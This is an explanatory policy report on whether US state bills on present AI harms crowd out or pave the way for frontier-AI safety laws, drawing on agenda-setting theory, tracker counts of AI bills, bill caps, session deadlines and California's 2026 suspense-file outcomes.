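# Do the many bills on present AI harms help or hinder laws on frontier AI?

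## Two kinds of AI bill and two claims about how they interact

US state legislatures began writing large numbers of laws about artificial intelligence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Lawmakers introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). Most of these bills deal with harm that people already suffer, such as fake sexual images or hiring software that discriminates. A handful deal with future disasters that the most powerful AI models might cause or help to cause. People who want laws against such disasters disagree about whether the bills on present harm help or hinder them. Those bills may use up the time and goodwill needed to pass a harder law, or they may get legislators used to regulating AI.

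A present-harm bill targets AI harms that are already occurring. Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, is a large example. As signed, it covered any system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's schooling, job, loan, health care, housing or insurance. It put duties on both the company that builds the system (the developer) and the company that uses it on the public (the deployer). One of its main aims was to reduce algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of race, sex, age or another legally protected trait. Most present-harm laws are much narrower. Two-thirds of the states have laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography, according to Kak and Myers-West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

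A frontier bill puts duties on developers of frontier models to prevent catastrophic harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents to the state. The New Republic summarises the law's "catastrophic risk" as the risk of serious injury to more than 50 people or of a billion dollars in damage. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was the first at state or national level to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

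A bill's group depends on the harm it targets, and bills in both groups can use the same legal tool. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its warnings about extreme risk, wrote a model bill called the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026). It would require independent testing of chatbots before release, the kind of check that people worried about bioweapons want for frontier models, but it is a present-harm bill because it covers chatbots that minors are likely to use. Other writers sort the bills differently. Brookings groups SB 1047 with a Virginia bill on algorithmic discrimination, as two broad bills that governors vetoed. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who criticised many of these bills, counts SB 1047 as part of one "torrent" of state AI laws. Legislators who are tired of AI bills may well group them together too.

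### How a bill moves through a state legislature

A legislator's staff draft a bill with the legislature's lawyers, often from text supplied by an outside group. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, for example, leaves a blank for the state's name. After the legislator introduces the bill, the chamber's leadership sends it to a policy committee, whose members hear witnesses, amend the text, and pass the bill on or let it die. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to a fiscal committee. California's appropriations committees put costly bills on a list called the suspense file, then decide in a single hearing which of them advance.

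A bill that passes committee goes to the floor, where the whole chamber votes. If it passes, it goes through committees and a floor vote again in the second chamber, which every state but Nebraska has. If the second chamber changes the text, the first has to agree to the new version. The bill then goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislatures can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote, but they seldom do.

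Real bills are less orderly. State Senator Scott Wiener added most of SB 53's frontier provisions in July 2025, months after he introduced the bill and after it had reached its second chamber. In New York, drafting continued after the final vote. The legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier bill, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of December to negotiate revisions with its sponsors and the legislative leaders.

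The two kinds of bill overlap at several of these points. The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard SB 53 in July 2025, and it also handles algorithmic discrimination. A California Assembly document on that subject discusses cases such as a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adopted in 2016 to predict which families its child welfare staff should investigate. The same members and the same few expert staff have to master both subjects, and both kinds of bill go to the same governor.

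### Why attention is scarce

The case for expecting bills to compete comes from two American political scientists, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, who study how governments choose which problems to take up. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they argue that policymakers have plenty of information, because lobbyists, agencies, academics and constituents press it on them for free, but lack the attention to deal with it. Each problem they take up "almost always consumes precious agenda space", which can crowd out others. A warning that would bring action in a quiet year may therefore bring none in a busy one, even if the danger is the same and nobody has decided that it matters less.

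Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, give a statistical argument for this picture. If a government tracked several indicators of trouble, gave each a sensible weight, and adjusted policy in proportion to the weighted total, then by the central limit theorem its policy changes would form roughly a bell curve, however skewed each indicator was. They simulated this with 10,000 random draws for each of five skewed indicators and measured the kurtosis of the sum, which is higher when a distribution has a sharp peak and fat tails. With equal weights, kurtosis was 2.94, against 3.0 for a true bell curve. When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, it rose to 5.65, meaning many tiny changes and a few very large ones. Changes in the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003 have the same shape as the simulation with unequal weights. Jones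 and Baumgartner infer that decision makers focus on one indicator, neglect the rest, and change policy abruptly when something they neglected becomes impossible to ignore.

Institutions add friction on top. In the simplest version of the model,

R = bS − C

where R is the government's response, S the strength of the signal, b the benefit it draws from the information, and C the cost of getting everyone to agree. When C is high, only strong signals lead to policy. Jones and Baumgartner then point out that C is not really fixed, since opponents may not bother to block a small change but will organise against a large one. This matters for AI. A ban on sexual deepfakes has few enemies and a frontier bill has rich ones, so the first would pass more easily than the second even if neither had any effect on the other.

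Their work also gives two reasons to doubt that the total amount of attention is fixed. Institutions can handle many issues at once through committees and agencies, even if leaders cannot. And the more a government looks for problems, the more it finds, each of which could lead to a new programme. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern the "paradox of search" in a later book, which the Comparative Agendas Project describes.

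Much therefore depends on what legislators treat as one topic. If "AI" is a single item on a crowded agenda, a bill about chatbots and children raises the priority of AI as a whole, which may help a frontier bill. If hearing slots and knowledgeable staff are scarce among the people who already work on AI, the chatbot bill competes with the frontier bill for them. The budget data don't show which of these describes a state legislature.

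### Policy windows and spillover

In 1984 John Kingdon, another political scientist, asked why an idea can wait for years and then become law. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains his answer, which is that three things that develop separately have to come together. People must be paying close attention to a problem. A workable solution must already exist, because attention moves on before anyone can draft one. And policymakers must have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called the short period when all three coincide a window of opportunity. Most windows close before anybody uses them, sometimes because the problem appears to have been fixed, according to The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*.

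Meanwhile, the backers of a solution revise it until enough people will accept it, a process Kingdon called softening. Frontier bills went through something similar. After the veto of SB 1047, a California working group spent the following year on a report about frontier AI policy, according to News From The States. The next bills in California, New York and Michigan relied mainly on transparency and dropped the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including its liability for developers.

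Kingdon also noticed that a major change in one area could set off changes in neighbouring ones, which he called spillover. Hudson, in *Spill over*, quotes Zahariadis's explanation that spillover works when policy entrepreneurs, the people who push a pet solution, carry a winning coalition from one issue to another. A law that passes without a coalition behind it therefore leaves none to carry over.

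More attention does not guarantee more laws, either. In *Spillover Through Shared Agendas*, Ring-Ramirez and Earl cite a 2009 study by Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule in which environmental protest led to more congressional hearings on the environment but not to more legislation. Hearings on chatbots might likewise fail to advance frontier bills.

### The displacement claim

The displacement claim is that present-harm bills use up attention, time or political will that frontier bills need. In its full form, the claim is that more frontier bills, or stronger ones, would have passed without the present-harm bills.

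Hardly anyone defends the claim in that form. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht comes closest. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he argues that people concerned with frontier risk should put their resources into keeping the frontier debate on track. He would give up a broad range of state AI laws, through federal preemption (federal law that overrides state law on the same matter), in exchange for narrow frontier safety rules. But his argument is about how advocates spend their effort, not how legislators spend their time. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he had already judged the policy window after ChatGPT too small for frontier-risk groups' ambitions, but he did not attribute this to bills about deepfakes or hiring.

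The law professor Peter Salib, in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), calls the average proposed AI bill "horrible" and the two frontier bills then in dispute, SB 1047 and RAISE, much better than average. If they fail, he expects worse law or no law. This is close to saying that bad bills drive out good ones, but he does not make that claim. Ball's explanation of the torrent of bills could also support it, though his own complaint is different. He thinks most of the legislators who draft these bills feel an urge "to do something about AI". If any AI law would satisfy that urge, they could satisfy it by passing whichever one is easiest to pass.

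Displacement can be deliberate. Cairney and Zahariadis describe older studies of power in which interested parties kept a dispute off the agenda by filling the debate with lesser matters. The White House's framework for federal AI legislation may fit this pattern. According to *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the framework covers child safety and data centers and calls for preempting state laws, but leaves out biological risk and loss of control over AI. Transformer interprets this as an attempt to split the coalition of people worried about AI. The omission alone doesn't show that child safety displaced frontier rules, since the administration might have left out frontier rules anyway.

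Some advocates make the opposite complaint. In an interview in the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast. DC Doesn't*, the institute's Sarah Myers West said of the US Senate's early work on AI that "fear-mongering about future AI harms" can distract from what lawmakers could do now. Like those who believe in displacement, she treats attention as limited, but she thinks present harms are losing it.

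### The normalisation claim

The normalisation claim is that present-harm bills make AI regulation familiar and so make frontier bills easier to pass. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, made nearly all of this argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said he would start with child safety because it is "politically salient and winnable right now", according to the record on openparliament.ca. Once a law sets the precedent that AI companies must meet safety standards like any other industry, he said, legislators can add more standards, such as a ban on selling systems that can teach terrorists to make bioweapons. Tegmark put American support for the first step at about 95 percent in both parties and called its backers the "Bernie to Bannon coalition", after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. His institute's model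 bill on children fits the plan well because it requires independent testing before release, which a later law could extend to other dangers.

Tegmark's argument is almost exactly Kingdon's spillover, and it has the same weakness. The coalition has to stay together when the subject changes, and a parent who wants safer chatbots may have no view on bioweapons. The first law also has to set the right precedent. A statute that punishes people for sharing fake nude images doesn't put any duty on model developers or get legislators used to the idea of safety testing, so the argument works much better for chatbot bills than for most deepfake bills.

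Other supporters are more cautious. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* says only that concern for children "might" raise attention to other risks. Leicht's *AI & Child Safety* agrees that AI policy will take shape around such flashpoints but argues against narrow solutions to them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) asked a US Senate committee for one regulatory framework that would respond to present harms and adapt as the risks grew. If a legislature adopted one, there would not be separate laws that could help or hinder each other.

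### What each claim predicts

The two claims lead to different expectations about things one can check.

| | If displacement holds | If normalisation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bill outcomes | Frontier bills stall more often in sessions crowded with present-harm bills; governors sign the narrow bills and veto the frontier bill | States with present-harm laws pass frontier laws sooner than similar states without them |
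| Sponsors | Legislators busy with present-harm bills stay away from frontier bills | Frontier sponsors start out on present-harm bills and bring their allies along |
| Legal text | Frontier provisions drop out as bills narrow towards present harms | Frontier bills reuse definitions, reporting duties and penalties from earlier laws |
| Enforcement | Deepfake and chatbot cases take up the attorney general's staff, and frontier duties go unchecked | Staff learn on the earlier laws and enforce frontier duties better |

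Some of these patterns could appear for other reasons. Brookings argues that the vetoes in California and Virginia showed how hard it is to pass broad AI laws, so other states turned to narrower ones. If so, the failure of a frontier bill helped produce present-harm bills, and the two would occur together without any displacement. Normalisation has a similar problem, because a rise in public worry about AI would bring more bills of both kinds. A sponsor who works on both kinds is also weak evidence for it. Reason describes two federal bills from Senator Josh Hawley, one on chatbots and minors and another on extreme AI scenarios, but he may distrust AI companies in general.

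Both claims can be true. Present-harm bills could take hearing time from a frontier bill one spring and, a year later, provide a definition for its drafters to copy and a group of members who have already voted for an AI law. They could help build a coalition for the floor vote but also add to the work of an attorney general's office with few staff. California shows how much the answer can depend on when one looks. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed 18 laws on more specific uses of AI, which looks like displacement. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which looks like normalisation. He mentioned neither effect when he explained the veto. He objected that SB 1047 would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and SB 53 required much less.

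## How many AI bills there are and what they cover

MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for hundreds of clients, lists fewer than 200 AI bills for 2023 in its running count, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, by which time every state had at least one. The number of AI laws enacted grew more slowly, from 99 in 2024 to 144 in 2025.

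Final totals for 2026 are not out yet. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU) publishes its annual figures each December. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, announced its year-end review on December 1 and reported that nearly every state in session had introduced AI bills, but gave no total. The largest figure so far is more than 1,500 bills in 45 states, from *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. Engine doesn't name the tracker it used, so the figure may not continue MultiState's series. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) had counted just over 800 bills by March 20, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

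The best count of new state AI laws comes from Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, which found 109 in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The NYU center that Brennen directs eventually counted 159 for all of 2025. If the second half of 2026 adds as many laws as the second half of 2025 did, the 2026 total will be about 147. California had enacted none by July 1. Its legislature then passed a new set of AI bills, and by mid-September Governor Newsom had signed several and had yet to decide on the rest, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

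Brennen thinks federal attempts to stop state AI laws may explain why fewer states have passed any. Legislative schedules are probably another reason. Texas, Montana and Nevada all enacted AI laws in 2025, but MultiState lists them among the four states whose legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years, so they could account for three of the ten missing states.

### Why the trackers disagree

The trackers differ mainly in what they count as an AI bill. MultiState's clients have many reasons to care about AI, so its list includes bills on driverless cars and facial recognition, study committees, and budget items for AI education. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, counted only 210 bills in 42 states for the same year. They wrote for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data and technology policy, and kept only bills that could directly or indirectly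 affect companies developing or using AI. They dropped changes to criminal law, bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education, and bills that mention AI in passing. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), a law firm's running list with a similar purpose, also leaves out bills on government use of AI, which Gluck and colleagues keep if the bills would bind companies that sell to agencies.

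Other counts fall in between. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, found nearly 600 bills and 73 laws by late October 2025. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the 2025 total at roughly 100 laws, in 38 states. NYU found laws in 46 states. For 2024, Built In cites a software trade group's count of 113 laws, while MultiState counted 99.

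| Tracker | What it counts | Bills, 2025 | Laws, 2025 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI, defined broadly | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| NCSL | AI bills in 18 categories, from health to housing | 1,033 | – | – |
| Transparency Coalition | AI-related bills | nearly 600 | 73 (late October) | 12% |
| Gluck and colleagues | Bills likely to affect companies | 210 | 20 (11 signed, 9 awaiting a governor) | 10% |
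| NYU | AI laws, with data-center laws counted separately | – | 159 | – |

A broad definition doesn't always produce the highest count. NYU's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) lists 345 technology laws of all kinds, including 159 on AI. That is 15 more AI laws than MultiState counts, even though NYU puts data centers in a separate group.

### How the definition changes the pass rate

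MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) has enough detail to work through an example. By late November 2025, MultiState had counted 1,136 bills and 136 laws, a pass rate of 12 percent. Suppose that an AI law has to require something of a private company that builds or uses AI. Then most of the 136 drop out:

- 65 restrict deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or share them.
- 19 put duties only on public agencies.
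- 26 contain no mandates at all, and do things like set up a study group or allow tests of driverless cars.

That leaves 26 laws. Calculating a pass rate requires applying the same test to the bills. MultiState doesn't sort introduced bills this way, but Gluck and colleagues sorted NCSL's list and found 295 bills that put obligations on industry and 685 that did not. Dividing 26 by 295 gives a pass rate of about 9 percent. The stricter definition therefore reduces the number of bills by three-quarters and the pass rate by a quarter.

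The 9 percent is rough because the two lists are not identical. Gluck and colleagues' own list gives nearly the same rate, 20 bills out of 210, if every bill that passed both chambers is counted. Governors had signed only 11 of those 20 when the list was compiled, and counting only signed bills lowers the rate to 5 percent. Newsom later vetoed at least one of the other nine, the LEAD for Kids Act, which covered children and chatbots. The rate is lower under the stricter definition because it excludes the laws that legislatures pass most readily, especially those on deepfakes. The 12 percent therefore overstates the odds that a bill regulating AI companies will pass.

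Double counting also distorts the pass rate. In New York, a senator and an Assembly member often introduce matching versions of one proposal. MultiState counts both versions as bills, but counts only one law if the proposal passes. If every proposal in a legislature had two versions and every proposal passed, the pass rate would be 50 percent. New York introduced more AI bills than any other state in 2025, according to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025), so counting its matching bills separately lowers the national rate too.

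In Colorado, the number of AI bills depends heavily on whether AI has to be a bill's primary subject. CAID (2026) lists 108 AI-related bills since 2017, but AI is the primary subject of only 38. Governors have signed 13 of those 38.

### What the bills are about

Most AI bills do not concern frontier models. In NCSL's list for 2025, health and government use each account for 13 percent of bills, education and private-sector use for 11 percent each, and criminal use for 9 percent. NCSL has no category for frontier models or catastrophic risk. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, an early review of more than 1,000 bills, found that the most common theme was how government uses and manages AI, with 223 bills.

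Even among bills that affect companies, few deal with frontier models. In the list that Gluck and colleagues compiled, 11.7 percent of bills dealt with automated decision-making and other high-risk uses, 10.9 percent with generative AI, 9.6 percent with employment and 8.8 percent with health. Frontier and foundation models made up 2.9 percent, or six or seven bills. Another 5.4 percent fell under "AI safety", a separate category that covers safety testing, published safety protocols and protection for whistleblowers. Only some of those would count as frontier bills, so the true share for 2025 is between about 3 and 8 percent. Frontier bills would make up a much smaller share of MultiState's 1,208 bills.

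Enacted laws focus even more on present harms. Of the 144 in MultiState's final count for 2025, 67 restrict deepfakes and two, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are frontier laws. That is two of the six or seven frontier bills introduced, a higher rate than for AI bills in general, though one more veto would have halved it. So there is no sign here that frontier bills failed more often than other AI bills in a crowded year, but legislators may still have held back from introducing more of them, or passed weaker versions.

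In early 2026, legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah proposed bills on catastrophic risk (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, 2026). Of these states, only Illinois has enacted one. With California and New York, that makes three states with frontier laws, the same number that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) gave in October. Connecticut adopted only one part of the California and New York model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

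Narrow consumer laws did better than broad bills against algorithmic discrimination, which nearly disappeared. Brennen counted at least six new laws by July that restrict how health insurers use AI, and several on software that changes prices from moment to moment. He thinks President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws may have influenced the mix of bills, because it listed child safety and data centers as areas that federal law should leave to the states. But he expects both areas would have drawn plenty of bills anyway.

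### The companion-chatbot wave

The biggest new subject of 2026 was companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a personal or emotional relationship with the user. By NYU's count, only California and New York enacted laws on these products in 2025. In the first half of 2026, legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them and enacted 14. Most of the new laws build on the two earlier ones, requiring operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to deal with risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

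The number of bills grew through the year. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found more than 60 in 30 states early in the session, and by November Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 in 37 states. Counts of the laws also vary with the definition. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) listed 12 laws in September and put at least eight laws on mental-health chatbots in a separate group. Two of the 12 date from 2025, which leaves ten new laws, compared with 14 in NYU's count. NYU's count is probably higher because it covers companion-chatbot "or similar" laws.

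Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols". Their evidence is the number of chatbot bills, which doesn't show that those bills displaced any others, and the same article describes growing interest in frontier bills. If Engine's total of 1,500 is about right, chatbot bills were roughly 8 percent of AI bills in 2026. Their share of legislators' attention may well have been larger, since Engine says no other category of AI bill came close.

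### Which party sponsors and passes them

Democrats introduce most AI bills, but a larger share of Republican bills pass. In the 2025 list, Gluck and colleagues found that Democrats were the main sponsors of 75 percent of introduced bills and 60 percent of enacted ones, while Republicans were the main sponsors of 25 percent and 40 percent. A Republican bill was therefore about twice as likely to become law. This may be partly because about 43 percent of Republican bills dealt with government oversight and strategy, against 27 percent of Democratic ones, and bills of that kind put fewer direct duties on companies. The party split among enacted bills also depended on which state legislatures were active at the time. Before California's legislature finished its session, Republicans had sponsored closer to 75 percent of enacted bills.

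Both parties took up chatbot legislation. In the first half of 2026, six states where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers enacted chatbot laws, as did eight where Republicans held all three. Brennen and colleagues had predicted at the end of 2025 that the parties would grow further apart on technology policy, but by July Brennen reported that they were increasingly working on the same subjects. Still, only 31 percent of the AI laws enacted in 2026 had sponsors from both parties, almost the same share as the year before. Republican chatbot bills were also more likely than Democratic ones to include strong age checks and parental oversight.

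By contrast, all three states with frontier laws are under Democratic control. Legislators in Republican-controlled Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced frontier bills in 2026 but enacted none. If the normalisation claim is right, the effect would be most noticeable in the eight Republican states with new chatbot laws, but it is too early to look for it there.

### Why introductions are a poor measure of effort

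The displacement claim is about the time and attention that bills take up, which the number of bills introduced doesn't measure. Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and many bills go no further. Of the 2025 bills on high-risk AI and automated decisions that Gluck and colleagues tracked, 19 failed to move past introduction and only five got beyond one chamber. Those 19 probably took some time to draft but almost no committee time or attention.

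Bill counts understate the work that goes into some other bills. Connecticut's SB 2 began in 2025 as a broad framework for high-risk AI. The state Senate cut it back to a bill mostly about transparency and passed it, but it did not become law. MultiState counts it as one of 1,208 bills, the same as a proposal for a study group. Counting laws is a better measure than counting bills, but it leaves out the work done on bills that fail.

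Some legislators also introduce bills that they don't expect to pass. Brennen and colleagues warned that the 2026 elections might bring more bills written for campaign speeches, especially on AI and children. The chatbot figures don't clearly show such an increase. Roughly 126 chatbot bills produced 14 laws, a pass rate of 11 percent. That is close to the 12 percent for all AI bills in 2025, and some of the chatbot bills were still pending when Brennen counted the laws.

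The same proposal can also appear in the bill totals for both 2025 and 2026, because some states require sponsors to reintroduce unfinished bills in the second year of a session. Of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over and 21 do not, according to MultiState.

A more useful number would be how many serious AI bills the same people had to deal with at the same time. The list that Gluck and colleagues compiled approximates this for one governor in one month. In September 2025, Newsom had eight of the listed bills to decide on. One was SB 53, and the other seven dealt with matters such as chatbots, digital replicas, employment, health care and the labelling of AI content.

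## Bill limits, session calendars and fiscal committees

AI bills are a very small part of what state legislatures handle. MultiState (2024) counted 246,405 state bills of all kinds over the 2023-24 sessions, or about 123,200 a year. The 1,208 AI bills of 2025 equal 0.98 percent of that yearly figure.

The percentage is approximate. The legislatures that meet only in odd-numbered years probably made 2025 busier than the average of 2023 and 2024, so the true share may be a little lower. It could also be higher, because MultiState's total seems to include resolutions and other measures that aren't bills. MultiState counts 5,564 for California, while Micheli (2026), in *A Historic Look at Bill Introductions in the California Legislature*, counts 4,756 bills introduced by the February deadlines of the same two years and says that fewer than 50 more arrive after each deadline. If every state's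 total were too high by the same proportion, the AI share would be about 1.15 percent. Using Engine's figure of 1,500 AI bills for 2026 doesn't change the share much either.

AI bills made up only about 1 percent of the bills introduced in 2025, so they are unlikely to stop a frontier bill by adding to legislators' total workload. If bills on present harms do hinder frontier bills, they must do so where capacity is more limited, such as under a rule that allows each member only a few bills, or in a committee where a handful of people read everything about technology.

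### Caps on bills per member

About a quarter of state legislatures limit how many bills each member may introduce, according to Capitol Weekly's *A quick look at limits on bill introductions*. Colorado's limit is five a year. Capitol Weekly lists limits of 15 for Tennessee and Virginia and six for Florida, where the cap applies only to the House. California legislators may each introduce 35 bills per two-year session, down from 50 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate before 2025.

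Supporters of bill caps want fewer "hero bills", superfluous proposals that take time from serious ones, according to a 1996 survey of legislatures in NCSL's *Inside the Legislative Process*. But a tight cap can also make two serious bills compete. Suppose a Colorado representative has one bill left and two ideas about AI. She thinks a chatbot bill has a 50 percent chance of becoming law and a frontier bill 10 percent. She would choose the frontier bill only if she thought that law would be at least five times as valuable. Without the cap, she would introduce both. In most states the bill on present harms is probably more likely to pass, so a tight cap should work against frontier bills.

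The effect is much weaker in California, where two AI bills take up 6 percent of a member's allowance, than in Colorado, where they take up 40 percent. A legislator may also drop a frontier bill to make room for a bill on housing or water rather than another AI bill.

Legislators can get around a cap in several ways. According to NCSL's survey, Colorado did not count committee bills toward its limit, and its Committee on Delayed Bills could let a member exceed it. The Florida House could waive its limit by a two-thirds vote. Several other chambers, including the Tennessee Senate, applied their caps only after the session had begun, so members could file as many bills as they liked beforehand. A member can also ask a colleague to introduce the bill, or put the text into an existing bill, as Wiener did with SB 53.

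Opponents of bill limits told NCSL that the limits encourage "Christmas tree" bills, broad bills with many provisions. A legislator under such a limit could address present AI harms and frontier risk in one bill, so the provisions on both would pass or fail together.

The pattern across states is only weak evidence that tight caps discourage frontier bills. Legislators in at least eight states have proposed bills on catastrophic risk, and none of those states is among the eight that Capitol Weekly lists with a cap of ten or fewer. But eight states picked at random would have about a 22 percent chance of including none of the tightly capped ones. Most of the tightly capped states also have Republican legislatures, which have so far enacted no frontier laws, with or without caps.

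### Short sessions and deadlines

Many legislatures meet for only part of the year. Texas holds a 140-day regular session every two years, and MultiState counted 13,092 Texas bills for 2023-24. If a frontier AI bill ran out of time there in 2025, its sponsor would have to wait until 2027, unless the governor called a special session and put the subject on its agenda.

A short session should hurt a frontier bill's chances more than those of a narrow present-harm bill, because the frontier bill takes more negotiation, as the long talks over New York's RAISE Act showed. All three states with frontier laws have legislatures that work for much of the year. But they are also large, Democratic-controlled states, so session length may have little to do with why they passed these laws.

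In NCSL's survey, 73 chambers had a deadline for introducing bills, and 47 required committees and the first chamber to finish work on bills by set dates. The deadline for a bill to leave its first chamber is often called the crossover deadline. Legislatures set these dates to avoid a rush at the end of the session, but each deadline also makes many bills come due together. California's appropriations committees acted on 978 bills on May 14, 2026, at the first of the year's two big fiscal hearings, according to *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,000 Bills* (2026) by RCRC, which represents the state's rural counties.

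Deadlines for introducing bills matter most when something happens after them. If a chatbot harms a child in March, or a company reports a dangerous capability in June, a California legislator cannot introduce a new bill that year without a waiver, but can amend one that is already moving. Some legislatures plan for this with skeleton bills, which members introduce in outline and fill in later. NCSL found them in 13 chambers, including the Illinois Senate. Deadlines therefore favor legislators who have a bill they can spare for a new purpose, and a tight cap on bills leaves fewer legislators in that position.

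Carryover rules make deadlines less strict within a two-year session. In August 2025, California legislators put off decisions on two AI bills until 2026, as LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices* reported. One would make independent AI auditors register with the state, and the other would require human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure such as dams. Both came back in August 2026 without counting again toward the bill limit.

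### How the suspense file works

AB 2023, a companion-chatbot bill, shows how California's suspense file works. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, wrote it to protect children. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it in April 2026, and by August it had reached the Senate Appropriations Committee.

The committee first decides whether a bill costs enough to go on the file. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* set the threshold at $50,000 in any one year from the state's General Fund or from private funds, or $150,000 from special funds. Members must judge a pilot project by what it would cost statewide. The Assembly's threshold is $150,000, according to a summary by the state's school boards association, *Legislature's Appropriations Committees hold critical suspense hearings* (CSBA, 2026). Fifty thousand dollars won't pay for one full-time state employee, so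 almost any bill that gives an agency substantial work goes on the Senate's file, including frontier bills and many present-harm bills.

On August 3 the Senate Appropriations Committee had 563 bills on its agenda. It placed AB 2023 on the suspense file by a vote of 7-0, along with ten other AI bills, according to the committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 3, 2026*. Cheaper bills skipped the file under Senate Rule 28.8 and moved directly toward the floor. One of them, AB 2025, would require disclosure of digitally altered images in the rental market.

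AB 2023 stayed on the file for the next ten days. During this time, the committee's expert staff, known as consultants, may work with sponsors on amendments, as Szigeti explains in *Final Suspense Hearings Clear the Way for End-of-Session Action* (2026). The official purpose of the wait is to consider the combined cost of all the bills before passing any. The committee can also make significant amendments without the sponsor's consent, according to the *Legislative Update* (2026) from CSAC, the state's association of counties.

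At a suspense hearing, nobody testifies, and the committee passes each bill, passes it with amendments, or holds it. Both appropriations committees announced their decisions on August 13. Any bill they held was dead, because 2026 was the second year of the session. The Senate committee passed AB 2023 unchanged by 6-1, and the bill then needed a floor vote by August 31.

A bill's fate depends on more than its cost. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers the state government, calls the suspense file a notorious way to kill politically awkward bills, with no discussion and few recorded votes. CSAC notes that many people see it as a way for the legislature to set priorities. A committee that settles hundreds of bills at once could hold a frontier bill to make room for a chatbot bill without saying so. The best public evidence of whether this happens is therefore which bills the committee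 holds and which it passes.

### What happened to AI bills on August 13, 2026

Outside groups give different totals for the bills the committees decided. RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026) gives about 700, CSBA's figures add up to 859, and CSAC gives 854. CSAC's total matches the committees' own lists. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 13, 2026* lists 561 suspense measures, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* lists 293. CSBA's total is higher because it includes five measures that the Senate committee postponed or sent on without a suspense decision.

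The lists include 25 measures on AI, leaving out data centers and driverless cars.

| | Senate committee | Assembly committee | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspense measures | 561 | 293 | 854 |
| Held | 149 (27%) | 80 (27%) | 229 (27%) |
| AI measures | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| AI: passed unchanged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| AI: passed with amendments | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| AI: held | 2 | 4 | 6 (24%) |

The committees treated AI bills much like other bills. They held 24 percent of AI bills, compared with 27 percent of all measures, and holding one more AI bill would have raised the AI figure to 28 percent. AI bills made up 2.9 percent of the file, which is small but about three times their share of bills nationally.

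Most of the AI measures the committees held were about present harms or uses. One dealt with copyrighted material in AI training data, and another with digital replicas in health care. A third would have set up a panel to assess AI's effects on workers, and a fourth would have created an AI working group. The last two would have put few duties on companies, so a light burden on industry doesn't keep a bill from being held. The Assembly committee's amendments were mostly small. For instance, in a bill on toys with chatbots, it clarified the word "toy", and in a bill on synthetic performers, it removed a reference to another bill.

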